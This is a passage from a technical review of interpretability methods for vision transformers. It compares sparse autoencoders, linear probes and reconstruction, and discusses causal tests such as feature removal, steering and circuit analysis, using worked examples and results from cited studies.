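Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. With TopK SAEs for CLIP, the match with the bird attributes improved up to 2,048 features, while T peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. On COCO, T also declined in the largest dictionaries for three of the four SAE types. The exception, Matryoshka SAEs, had lower scores overall.

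Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but this advice may not apply to SAEs trained on much more data. Their largest dictionary had 4,096 features, compared with 24,576 or more in several of the SAEs described earlier. They trained the bird SAEs on CUB, which has fewer than 12,000 images. With so few examples per feature, a large dictionary may learn details of particular photographs. Training dictionaries of the same sizes on millions of images would show whether the number of features or the shortage of data causes the decline.

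### One concept, many features

Groups of features may have worked better because an SAE often splits a concept that people see as one. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues argue in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) that the usual training loss encourages this splitting in images. For example, one feature may cover the left half of a lawn while another covers the right, or a feature for a staircase may not activate on parts of its middle.

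The loss for an image is a sum over its patches:

loss = Σ (reconstruction error of patch i + sparsity penalty of patch i)

Shuffling the patch activations would move the strengths with them and leave the total unchanged. The loss is therefore no lower when a feature covers a connected region than when it covers scattered patches.

DINOv2's activations depend on the layout of the patches. Mencattini and colleagues predicted a patch's activation from its neighbours, and then from the same number of random patches in that image. The neighbours explained more of the variance. Nearby patches also had more similar activations than distant ones in every layer.

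Splitting can even help reconstruction. Suppose sky and sea often appear together, and the SAE can activate only one feature for a patch on the horizon. A combined sky-and-sea feature then reconstructs the patch better than a feature for sky alone. Mencattini and colleagues cite their earlier work showing that the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error can be polysemantic, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right concepts.

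Their remedy, the spatial SAE, divides the description of each patch into two parts:

strengths = smooth part + local part

The encoder estimates the smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone and uses the local part to represent what is left. Extra loss terms favour similar smooth parts and different local parts in neighbouring patches. Edges and small objects can therefore still have their own features.

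They compared ordinary and spatial SAEs on DINOv2 activations for ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined and labelled every region. For each class, they found the feature that matched the labelled patches best and divided its F1 by that of a linear probe. They also measured region coherence, which compares the descriptions of patches within a region with those of patches in different regions, at equal distances. These are the results for TopK SAEs:

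| | Ordinary SAE | Spatial SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Best feature's F1, as a percentage of the probe's | 57.5 | 65.4 |
| Region coherence | 15.5 | 25.9 |

Both measures also improved for the three other types of SAE that Mencattini and colleagues tested. The improvement in F1 is the better evidence, because people drew the outlines without reference to any SAE. The gain in region coherence is less surprising, since the loss directly favours similar descriptions for neighbouring patches. The paper also reports better interpretability ratings, but a language model gave them.

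The spatial SAE reconstructs activations less accurately than the ordinary SAE, especially where they change quickly from patch to patch. It explained 0.11 less of the variance for slow changes across the image and 0.37 less for rapid ones. This is a serious drawback for studying boundaries, which are prominent among the features most useful for segmentation in DINOv2.

The smoother maps are also harder to interpret. The smooth part for a patch comes entirely from its neighbours, so a "grass" feature can be active on a patch because grass surrounds it. The loss penalises this if it makes the reconstruction worse, but the feature's strength no longer depends directly on that patch's activation. A cleaner heat map may therefore show less exactly what each token contains.

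Simulated data give more direct evidence about recovery, because the correct directions are known. Mencattini and colleagues generated 300 datasets for each type of SAE, with some concepts that spread over neighbouring patches and others that stay local. On average, the spatial SAE recovered the concepts better in 96% of the comparisons. The researchers avoided generating data from exactly the model that the spatial SAE assumes, but the data still combine smooth and local parts, which favours a method built to separate them.

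### Repeated runs and random baselines

Splitting also helps explain why two training runs can produce different dictionaries. One run might divide "striped belly" by species, and another by the bird's pose. If both reconstruct the activations equally well, the loss doesn't favour either. A feature that appears in only one run may still respond to a real pattern, but claims such as "the network has twelve features for dogs" may depend on the random start.

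Fel and colleagues describe this instability as a persistent problem of ordinary SAEs and chose an archetypal SAE for DINOv2 to reduce it. But a reproducible dictionary can still be wrong. PCA, for example, finds the same directions on every run, apart from their signs, even when concepts in superposition have to share those directions.

Mencattini and colleagues trained their SAEs from five random starts to estimate how much F1 varies. A stable average F1 doesn't show that the features are stable, because two runs could have the same average with quite different features. To test stability, a researcher has to match the directions from one run with those from another and measure how similar the pairs are.

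Random baselines test whether a score depends on training. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs for CLIP with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. The scores for matching labels and responding to edits were clearly lower in both controls, the latter almost zero. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all features, hardly changed. This average therefore can't show by itself that an SAE has learned anything, although the score may still help to rank individual features.

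Another common metric failed in the opposite direction, with the untrained SAE scoring higher than the trained ones. It measures whether images that are close neighbours in the original activations remain so in the SAE's encoding. Projecting vectors onto many random directions tends to preserve the distances between them, so an SAE can score well on this metric without finding concepts.

The label-matching score also needs a baseline, because larger untrained dictionaries match labels better just by having more features to choose from. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The trained SAEs still scored higher after this correction. SAE features also did better than random vectors in Olson and colleagues' comparison with WordNet categories. In vision models, then, trained dictionaries contain more recognisable concepts than random ones, at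 least by measures that use human labels.

### Mixtures of prototypes

Better metrics and more stable training would not help if activations aren't sums of independent directions in the first place. Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which a token is a sum of mixtures. Each mixture combines a few prototypes from one group:

h = (mixture of animals) + (mixture of colours) + (mixture of textures) + …

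mixture = z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + …, where no z is negative and all the z in a group add up to 1

Here p₁ and p₂ are prototypes, such as brown and white in the colour group. A token from a rabbit's fur might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, halfway between brown and white among the colours, and close to "fluffy" among the textures. Only a few groups contribute to any one token.

The name comes from geometry. All possible mixtures of a group's prototypes form a convex polytope, a solid shape with flat sides and prototypes at its corners. The Minkowski sum of several shapes contains every point that can be made by adding one point from each shape.

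**The argument from attention.** The hypothesis follows the structure of an attention module. Because a head's attention weights are positive and sum to one, its output is a mixture of value vectors. The module multiplies each of these mixtures by a matrix and adds up the results:

output = Σ over heads of W(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …)

Each head has its own W, weights α and values v. The output is therefore always a sum of mixtures.

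This is correct for a single image, but the value vectors that serve as prototypes change from image to image, and the hypothesis requires fixed ones. The residual stream also contains the outputs of the feed-forward modules, which don't average anything. Attention can therefore produce sums of mixtures, but the finished activations may not consist of a fixed set of prototypes.

DINOv2's training gives another reason to expect prototypes. It compares the student's and teacher's outputs through their scores on about 128,000 learned prototypes, with separate sets for the whole image and for patches. But these scores come from extra layers after the ViT, so the ViT's tokens need not have the same structure.

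**Evidence from DINOv2.** Fel and colleagues found several ways in which their dictionary departs from the usual picture of sparse, nearly perpendicular directions:

- Some directions form tight clusters, and the dictionary as a whole is less evenly spread than random vectors.
- Some pairs of features point in almost opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts.
- Linear decoders can recover a patch's exact position almost perfectly up to layer 8. By the last layers, the information about position has shrunk to roughly two dimensions.
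- The tokens of a single image lie in a connected region with few dimensions, even after the researchers remove the information about position.

Some of these findings are consistent with features being directions. An SAE's feature strengths can't be negative, so it needs two opposite features to describe a single axis from white to black. Fel and colleagues also suggest that the clusters may arise because activations vary more in some directions than in others, and an SAE uses more features where there is more to reconstruct. Their archetypal SAE may add to the clustering because it builds its directions from averages of real activations.

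They also tested the hypothesis more directly in three ways. In one, they moved in a straight line from one token to another and found that the intermediate points were soon far from any real token, while paths that went from neighbour to neighbour stayed close to the data.

Such paths stay close largely because they are built to pass through real tokens. The result for straight lines conflicts with the simplest form of the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is itself convex and so contains every point on a straight line between two of its members. The hypothesis can accommodate the result if different tokens use different groups of prototypes, or if real tokens fill only part of the shape. A curved surface would also explain it.

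The second test used archetypal analysis, which describes every token as a mixture of prototypes from a single group. With only 10 prototypes per image, it reconstructed the tokens more accurately than the SAE. However, it had the advantage of choosing new prototypes for each image, while the SAE had to use one dictionary for all images.

Mixtures of 10 prototypes span at most nine dimensions. PCA with nine components, fitted to the same image, would reconstruct the tokens at least as well, because it finds the best nine-dimensional fit. The result supports the claim that an image's tokens occupy few dimensions, but it doesn't show that they are mixtures. A fairer test would fit one set of prototypes to many images and compare it with an SAE on new images.

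In the third test, the prototypes fell into groups that tended to be active together. Ordinary co-occurrence could also produce this pattern, since grass, trees and sky often appear in the same photograph. Fel and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that other kinds of geometry could look the same.

If the hypothesis is right, an SAE might still find many of the prototypes, but researchers would misread their strengths. A token for fur halfway between brown and white would lie between the "brown" and "white" prototypes, so more brown would mean less white. The SAE could activate each at half strength, and someone who treats them as independent directions might conclude that both colours are faint. A concept also wouldn't grow stronger without limit along its direction, because a token can't go beyond the prototype.

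The hypothesis also implies that activations from one layer may not be enough to identify the groups. A regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of three line segments, but it is also the sum of two triangles that point in opposite directions. Someone who sees only the hexagon can't tell whether it came from three groups of two prototypes or two groups of three. Fel and colleagues therefore suggest using attention weights and earlier layers, which an ordinary SAE doesn't use, to find out how the network computed the activation.

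### Adding structure to the SAE

Other researchers have kept linear directions but changed how the SAE learns them, as in the spatial SAE. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, also use relations between patches, including the attention weights that ordinary SAEs ignore. They took activations from the language-model layers of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. Those layers process image and text tokens together, so the results may not carry over to the layers of a ViT.

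Their structured SAE first divides each image into regions of patches that attend strongly to one another and lie close together. It then adds two penalties, based on how active each feature is in each region. If s₁, s₂, … are one feature's total activity in regions 1, 2 and so on, its exclusive penalty is

(s₁ + s₂ + …)²

A feature with an activity of 1 in two regions incurs a penalty of 4, while two features that each cover one region incur a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The penalty therefore encourages features to specialise.

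The group penalty adds up the activity of all features in a region, where a feature's activity is the square root of the sum of its squared strengths across the region's patches. One feature that covers four patches at strength 1 adds √4 = 2 to the penalty, while four features that each cover one patch at strength 1 add 4 in total. Training therefore favors using one feature for the whole region.

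Liao and colleagues measured the overlap between the patches that activate a feature and the region it fits best, on a scale from 0 to 1. In layer 15, the average overlap rose from 0.516 to 0.594, and both kinds of SAE explained over 99% of the variance. The structured SAE also used far fewer active features. But the same grouping method produced the regions for both training and this test, so the higher overlap mainly confirms that the penalties work. Testing the features against outlines drawn by people, as Mencattini and colleagues did, would show whether they fit visual concepts better.

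The exclusive penalty could also discourage some correct features. If a photograph shows two dogs on opposite sides of a lawn, a single "dog" feature should be active in both regions, but the penalty is lower when each dog has a different feature. The method might therefore reduce splits within an object but introduce new ones between objects of the same kind.

Spatial and structured SAEs therefore only partly answer Fel and colleagues. Results from these SAEs show that some fragmentation comes from the training loss, so fragmented features alone are no reason to give up linear directions. But both kinds of SAE reconstruct each activation as a weighted sum of directions, and neither requires the strengths within a group to add up to a fixed total. Deciding between directions and mixtures would take a comparison in which a direction-based method and a mixture-based method each learn one dictionary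 from the same images, use equally long descriptions, and are tested on reconstructing new images and matching human labels.

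## Does the model use what these methods find?

A property that a probe can read, or a clear SAE feature, may have no effect on the model's output. For example, the final patch tokens of a supervised ViT still contain some readable information about depth, but the classifier doesn't use those tokens. Researchers test whether a property or feature affects the output by editing the activations.

### Why readable information may go unused

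Suppose a unit in a later layer depends on the activation h only through the weighted sum u·h, and a feature has the direction w. Adding any amount α of the feature changes the sum to

u·(h + αw) = u·h + α(u·w)

If w is perpendicular to u, the last term is zero and the unit can't respond to the feature, even if the feature separates dogs from cats well. The model doesn't use a feature if this is at least approximately true of every later computation that affects the output.

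Machine unlearning alters a trained network so that it stops recognising something. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested several unlearning methods on ResNet-18, a convolutional network. Four of them reduced its accuracy on the forgotten class of CIFAR-10 to about 0%, but new linear probes on the activations still recognised that class 70% to 83% of the time. The probes could therefore read information that the network's own classifier no longer turned into the right answer.

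SAE features need the same test. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trains SAEs on a toy model whose true features are known. It argues that even if a learned direction matches a true feature exactly, changing it may not have the expected effect. Its test removes one feature and divides the fall in the corresponding output by the average change in all the other outputs. If the corresponding output falls by 0.8 and the others change by 0.02 on average, the ratio is 40. A ratio near 1 means that removing the feature affected the corresponding output about as much as the others.

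### Removing, replacing and increasing

Let ŵ be a direction of length 1 and a = h·ŵ the activation's component along it. Researchers mostly use three edits:

- Removal sets the component to zero: h′ = h − aŵ
- Replacement sets it to a typical value t, such as the mean or median over many images: h′ = h − (a − t)ŵ
- Steering adds a chosen amount: h′ = h + αŵ

For an SAE feature with direction d, changing the strength from s to s′ adds (s′ − s)d to the activation.

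Replacing a component with its average is often a fairer test than setting it to zero. Suppose the component is 5 for dogs and 4 for all other animals, with an average of 4.5. Setting it to zero changes a dog's activation by 5, while using the average changes it by only 0.5. The network has never received a value near zero, so its output might change when the component is zeroed even if it ignores the difference between 4 and 5.

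Removing a feature tests whether the network needs it, and steering tests whether increasing it is enough to change the output. Removal can have little effect because the network has other evidence for the same answer. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) reports such a case in a ResNet-18 with 10 classes, where a "tower" feature responded to both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Flovik suppressed it by shrinking the classifier weights on the coordinates that the feature uses. Accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches, probably because churches also have steeples and stained glass. In a ViT-B/16, Flovik could disable one class with little effect on the others by suppressing features for the whole class.

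### Removing what a probe reads

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed for language models, applies the removal test to probes:

1. Train a linear probe for a property at one layer and remove its direction from every activation.
2. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and continue until probes do no better than guessing. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).
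3. Run the rest of the network on the edited activations and measure the change in its output.
4. Repeat the test with the same number of random directions.

*Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) used a probe to predict the value of the answer from activations in the middle of a small language model that does sums. It then removed the directions the probe relied on, in two rounds. Removing random directions instead left the model's accuracy at 100%, which supports the paper's conclusion that the model needs information about that value.

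INLP can remove far more than the property. For a yes-or-no property, let m₁ and m₀ be the average activations with and without it. Mean projection removes only the direction m₁ − m₀. This makes the two averages equal, so no linear classifier can reach a lower cross-entropy than one that ignores the activation. INLP instead removes the probe's weight vector, which usually points in a somewhat different direction. Part of the difference between the averages then remains, so INLP needs another round, which removes another direction.

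*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that equalises the averages while changing the activations as little as possible. Using it to remove information about parts of speech from BERT affected the model's word predictions mainly at layer 11, although probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, but it removed hundreds of dimensions, so the loss of information about parts of speech may not be the cause.

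*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) confirms that this is a serious problem. In two of three cases, removing random directions damaged the language model's performance more than INLP did, but this never happened with mean projection or LEACE. Giving the correct labels back to the edited models also restored performance better after these two methods than after INLP. However, even perfect linear removal can leave information that a nonlinear block could use, so a small effect doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the property.

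There is little evidence on whether ViTs use what these methods find. Sanghavi removed the direction of a depth probe but measured the effect on the probe, not on the network's classifications. The most relevant experiment is in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025), which probed for whether two patches belong to the same object.

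A linear probe isn't suited to this question. It gives each patch a number and adds the two numbers. If patches of a dog get p and patches of a cat get q, then two dog patches score 2p, two cat patches score 2q, and a mixed pair scores p + q, exactly halfway between. No threshold can accept both matching pairs and reject the mixed one. Li and colleagues therefore used a quadratic probe, which projects each token x and y to a small number of dimensions and takes a dot product, much as an attention head does:

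score = (W₁x)·(W₂y) + b

In the large DINOv2 model, this probe reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different objects". Accuracy was 84.2% for a supervised ViT and 82.9% for CLIP, but only 76.3% for MAE, which learns to reconstruct hidden patches.

Li and colleagues then randomly exchanged the component that the probe reads between the patches of an image, at layer 18 of DINOv2:

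| Share of patches shuffled | Segmentation by class | Segmentation by object | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |

The segmentation scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and correct regions, fell, but the researchers had retrained the segmentation heads on the edited activations. The fall therefore shows that the information became harder to read, not that DINOv2 had used it. The rise in the DINO loss is better evidence of use, because this loss compares the network's outputs with those of its teacher. Still, the results don't show how much damage an equally large shuffle along random directions would do.

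The shuffled component may contain information about position as well as object identity, so shuffling might disturb both. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that such probes are much better at grouping patches of the same object when the patches are close together. The paper leaves to future work a causal test that changes the positional information. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between object binding and performance on other tasks.

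### Editing SAE features

Stevens and colleagues edited single SAE features and compared the outputs before and after. When they reduced a CLIP model's feature for blue feathers in a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. In DINOv2, they suppressed a feature for sand in every patch of a beach scene. A linear segmentation head then labelled the sandy areas as "earth, ground" or "water", and its labels for the other areas hardly changed.

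Both changes are what we would expect from the feature labels, and the beach result is especially useful because the edit affected only the intended part of the scene. But Stevens and colleagues found their features through an interactive interface and present selected examples, so the success rate is unknown. They also trained the segmentation head themselves, so the result shows that DINOv2's last block passes the feature on to such a head, but not that DINOv2 needs the feature for its own training objective.

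Joseph and colleagues measured how many features can steer CLIP's output. They compared the vector of an image with the text vectors of 5,000 words, which gives a probability for every word. They then set one feature to a high strength in all patches and compared the probabilities before and after. If pᵥ and p′ᵥ are the probabilities of word v before and after steering, the steerability of the feature is the average over images of

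Σ (p′ᵥ − pᵥ)²

The score is close to 1 if no word is likely at first and steering shifts all the probability to a single word, and about 0.1 if steering spreads the probability evenly over 10 words. Joseph and colleagues counted features above 0.1 as steerable. Of the 12,000 layer 11 features tested, 1,322 (11%) passed, and about 100 came close to a perfect score. Across the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features passed.

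The score doesn't measure whether the words are related. A feature labelled "apache" spread the probability over the related words "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue", but a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" could score just as well. A low score can also mean that the vocabulary lacks the right word. One feature promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", but none of them much more than the others.

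The steering strength, α, is a bigger concern. Joseph and colleagues set it to 150 because larger values made no further difference. Layer normalisation removes overall scale, so as α grows, norm(h + αd) approaches norm(d), where h is the activation and d is the feature's direction. Since norm(d) does not depend on the image, the test at such strengths may mostly measure which words lie close to that direction. It provides little evidence about whether CLIP uses the feature at its normal strength.

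In a sample of a quarter of the directions in layer 11, steering along SAE features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, and steering along neurons reached about 50. But the SAE has 49,152 features, while the "neurons" appear to be the residual stream's 768 coordinates. If so, the samples contained about 12,300 features and 192 neurons, and the neurons reached more words per direction tested. The SAE reached more words in total because it has many more directions. Steering along as many random directions as SAE features would test whether training the SAE matters.

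Their removal tests use normal images and are more informative. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, CLIP's classification of gender depends partly on whether the person is blond. In Waterbirds, CLIP's classification of a bird depends on whether the background is land or water. Joseph and colleagues selected features that were more active when the misleading property was present, and set them to zero in one layer at a time. The table gives accuracy on the group of images that CLIP classified worst.

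| Task | No edit | Best layer, strict selection | Best layer, loose selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) | 86.7% (layer 9) |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% (layer 2) | 36.6% (layer 5) |

Loose selection allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%. Removing random features changed the worst-group scores by about one point at most, so the gains depend on which features the researchers removed. The gains under strict selection are small. The CelebA scores change in steps of 0.56 points, as they would for a group of 180 images. If the group is that size, the improvement from 77.8% to 81.1% amounts to six images. Choosing the best of 12 layers and several SAEs also makes the gains look larger. Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are easier to separate in earlier layers and localised properties such as blond hair in later ones, but two tasks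 are too few to establish this.

The results for typographic attacks are stronger. Writing "tiger" on a photograph can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. Removing 495 features that respond to such text, about 1% of the dictionary, raised accuracy on three sets of attacked images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 points, so the edit was fairly specific. These features help written words influence CLIP's classifications.

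### Circuits of features

Single edits don't show how a network builds one feature from others, so in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim and colleagues linked the SAE features of neighbouring layers into a graph. Each feature's node is its average strength over all the tokens of an image. Each layer also has a node for the part of the activation that its SAE failed to reconstruct.

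They estimated the importance of the link from an earlier feature u to a later feature d as

(effect of d on the output) × (effect of u on d) × (u − u′)

The two effects are gradients (the change per unit of increase), and u′ is the median of u over the dataset. The output is the target class's score minus the average score of all classes. Suppose u is 3 in this image and its median is 0. If each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 2 to the output, the link has an importance of 2 × 0.5 × (3 − 0) = 3. This estimates how much the output would change if u returned to its median, and it is exact only if the effects are linear.

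To find a circuit, Kim and colleagues chose the k features in the last layer with the most influence on the class. In the layer before, they chose the k features with the strongest total links to those already chosen, and they repeated this step back to the first layer. Gradients in ViTs tend to be noisy, so they used a correction that blocks some paths through attention and normalisation.

They tested a circuit by setting everything outside it to its median value. If m is the class score with the circuit, m₀ the score with everything at its median, and m₁ the score with nothing changed, then

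faithfulness = (m − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the class score. The table gives the results for 1,500 ImageNet images.

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |

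These figures are areas under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Kim and colleagues measured faithfulness at 11 sizes, from no features to all of them, and limited each value to between 0 and 1. The 94.1% figure therefore doesn't mean that a small circuit reproduces 94.1% of the class score.

The random neurons' area of almost exactly 25% suggests that the curve uses a linear scale for circuit size. On that scale, the area would be exactly 25% if circuits reproduced nothing with up to half of the neurons and everything with all of them, because these were the two largest sizes tested and a straight line connects them. If so, circuits with less than a tenth of the features can contribute at most 10 percentage points to the total. The example circuits that Kim and colleagues show have only three features per layer, so circuits of that size hardly affect the area.

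The neurons are a weak baseline, since they again appear to be coordinates of the residual stream. But the difference between chosen and random features is large in all three networks, so the links identify features that matter for the output. The gradient correction accounts for much of this, having raised the faithfulness of the supervised ViT's feature circuits from 74.2% to 94.1%. Some of the faithfulness may also come from the nodes for reconstruction errors, which have no interpretation.

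A related measure, completeness, tests how much of the class score remains when only the circuit is set to its median. By this measure, the feature circuits accounted for over 99% of the score in every network. But random features reached 78% to 90%, so completeness separates good circuits from bad ones less well.

Faithfulness could be high even if the links inside the circuit were wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore removed the circuit's features in one layer and measured how much its features in later layers weakened. They call this measure causality and again report it as an area under a curve. Feature circuits scored 54.5% for the supervised ViT, 54.8% for DINOv2 and 53.8% for CLIP, compared with 31% to 36% for random features. The links are thus better than chance, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the chosen features' effect on the output. An older method designed for convolutional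 networks had the same causality in DINOv2 and slightly higher causality in the other two networks, but its faithfulness was only 37% to 56%.

In one example, the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple contains features for green in layers 0 to 5, a feature for round shapes in layer 6 and one for round fruit in layer 8. By layer 9, it has a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths. Kim and colleagues also replaced the class score with the strength of a chosen feature to find out what produces that feature. A detector for the upper half of curves in layer 3 depended on simpler curve and line detectors, which in turn depended on colour contrasts in layer 0. Position features from the first layers contributed to a feature for the left side of objects. These examples suggest the network uses its line and position features to build others, though averaging over tokens hides which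 patches exchanged the information.

The best test of the circuits used classes for which ImageNet classifiers rely on misleading clues, such as the graffiti often found on freight cars or the eucalyptus trees where koalas often sit. For each of seven such classes, Kim and colleagues examined the circuit of one image, identified the feature for the misleading clue, and removed it from the network. They then compared the class scores of images that show the object with those of images that show only the clue.

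The unedited ViT gave the real object the higher score in 85.4% of such pairs, averaged over the classes, and the edited ViT did so in 90.4%. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses all the training images of each class reached 91.7%, so removing one feature per class, found from a single image, achieved about four-fifths of that method's improvement. The test is convincing because it measures the model's output on other images, though it covers only classes with a known problem.

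### Where a feature fires and what causes it

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) looked for the patches that cause a feature to fire, which may not be the patches where it fires most strongly. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on each layer of a large CLIP model. For each feature, they used an attribution method to trace its activation back through the SAE encoder and the ViT, assigning part of the activation to every input patch.

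One feature, called "Despair", was most active on a patch of empty floor. The attribution pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature fired only when a frowning face was also present. Someone who looked only at the most active patch could have labelled the feature a floor detector.

Han and colleagues tested the attributions by starting with a blank image and adding patches of the original image one at a time. They added first either the patches the attribution method weighted most or those where the feature was most active. The feature recovered faster with the attribution ordering in all the layers they compared. The gain was modest for most features, which were active on the patches showing what they represent. A blank image with a few patches is an unusual input, but this applies to both versions of the test.

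Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Before layer 9, features rarely fired away from their cause, and the few that did were active only on the CLS token. The share of features firing away from their cause was highest in layer 22 of 24, at about 14%. With 100 features, this estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective. Heat maps of feature activity are therefore usually reliable for locating a feature's cause in early layers, but less so in late ones. The experiment examined what makes features fire but not their effects, so a feature with a well-understood cause may still have no effect on CLIP's output.

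### When the edit itself causes the change

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, so when an edited reconstruction replaces h, both the edit and the reconstruction error change the output. With one of Joseph and colleagues' SAEs, trained on the output of CLIP's feed-forward module in layer 1, the unedited reconstruction raised CLIP's loss from 3.41 to 4.52. They report that this SAE recovers 91% of the loss, but that figure is high only because the baseline is setting the module's output to zero, which raises the loss to 16.3.

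Stevens and colleagues avoided the problem by adding the reconstruction error back after the edit. If s and s′ are the lists of strengths before and after the edit, the new activation is

h′ = (Ds′ + b) + (h − Ds − b) = h + D(s′ − s)

With no edit, this returns exactly h. Another solution, from *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), is to compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one. The network still runs on imperfect activations, but the comparison isolates the effect of the edit.

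Adding the error back has a drawback in removal tests. If the SAE represents only part of a concept, the rest stays in the activation as part of the error. Some of the concept also stays if the SAE splits it over several features and the researcher removes only one. In either case, the network may seem not to need a concept that it uses.

Edits can also produce activations that no real image would cause. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) deliberately work far from normal inputs. They give a vision-language model an empty image, increase one SAE feature in its image encoder, and ask the language model what it sees. The answers help to label the features and show that the language model can respond to them, but it may respond differently when the same feature appears among many others in a photograph.

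*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) used a trained decoder to turn edited activations back into pictures, which makes some failures visible. The paper compared two ways of strengthening a feature of the CLS token in DINOv3 by editing patch tokens. Following the gradient directly soon changed the brightness and appearance of the whole picture, and the feature stopped responding as intended. Restricting the edit to the directions of the most relevant patch features produced gradual, local changes, such as a bird's brown neck turning grey with black spots.

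Gu and colleagues then measured whether the target feature had moved in the intended direction. It had for 87.0% of the edits to CLS features but only 64.4% of those to patch features, where chance would give about 50%. They attribute the failures to the limits of both the SAEs and the decoders. An edit that fails to move its target can't show whether the network uses that feature.

Researchers can reduce these problems by keeping edited feature strengths within the range that real images produce, and by comparing the results with random edits of the same size. Even then, the combination of features can be unnatural. For example, "Granny Smith" at full strength and "green" at its median are each ordinary values, but they may never occur together in a real photograph.

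## Where do reconstruction, probes and sparse autoencoders agree and disagree?

Reconstruction, probes and SAEs can describe the same layer differently even when all three work as intended, because they emphasize different parts of an activation. A made-up layer with two activation values shows how.

### One layer, three answers

Suppose the images in a collection differ in only two ways. The overall brightness a is +1 for a bright image and −1 for a dark one. The value b is +1 if a small mark is present in one corner and −1 if it is absent. All combinations are equally common. Brightness changes every pixel, so it accounts for 99% of the pixel variance, and the mark accounts for 1%. The layer stores the two values in separate directions:

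h₁ = 0.5a + noise

h₂ = 5b + noise

The noise in each direction is independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1. The layer therefore stores the mark ten times as strongly as the brightness.

A linear inverter estimates a from h₁ and b from h₂. The best one recovers a share of each value's variance equal to the signal's variance divided by the total variance:

brightness: 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 20%

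mark: 25 / (25 + 1) = 96%

In pixels, the reconstruction recovers 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 96%, or about 21% of the variance. This number measures how much of the picture one can rebuild when every pixel counts equally. It barely depends on the mark, and would fall by only one percentage point if the layer lost the mark completely.

A probe for the mark checks whether h₂ is positive. It is wrong only if the noise exceeds 5 in the wrong direction, which happens in fewer than one in three million images. A probe for brightness checks whether h₁ is positive. It is right if the noise in the wrong direction stays below 0.5, which happens 69% of the time. These rates measure how reliably a probe can read a chosen property, however few pixels that property affects.

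The third method is a dictionary with a single direction, whose strength can be positive or negative. The variance is 1.25 along h₁ and 26 along h₂, so the best choice is h₂, the direction of the mark, which explains 26/27.25, or 95%, of the activation variance. Someone who saw only this dictionary would think the layer represents little besides the mark. The brightness signal makes up 0.25/27.25, or 0.9%, of the activation variance, but 99% of the pixel variance.

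Some of these numbers also depend on scale. Dividing h₁ and h₂ by their standard deviations, as Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal did with the coordinates of CLIP's activations, doesn't change how well the best inverter and the probes do. But a single direction then explains only 50% of the variance, and training the dictionary does not favor the mark. Similarly, an image score that gave brightness and the mark equal weight would rise from 21% to 58%. None of the numbers measures whether later blocks use either value.

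### Comparing the findings by property

Some studies apply two of the methods to the same activations. Klotz et al. and Mencattini et al., for example, compared SAE features with linear probes. But most of the comparison has to draw on studies of different models. Even two ViT-B/16 networks can differ in their training data. Rathjens et al. describe theirs as pretrained on JFT-300M, while Sanghavi used one trained on ImageNet-21k. A disagreement in the table may therefore come from the networks rather than the methods.

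| Property | Reconstruction | Linear readout | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | ViT-B/16, last block: altered colours survive | | Supervised ViT, layers 0–5: green features for an apple |
| Fine detail | ViT-B/16, last block: recognisable but blurred | ViT-B/16, first to last layer: score for patch embeddings falls from 0.127 to 0.085 | Supervised ViT, layer 0: corners within one patch |
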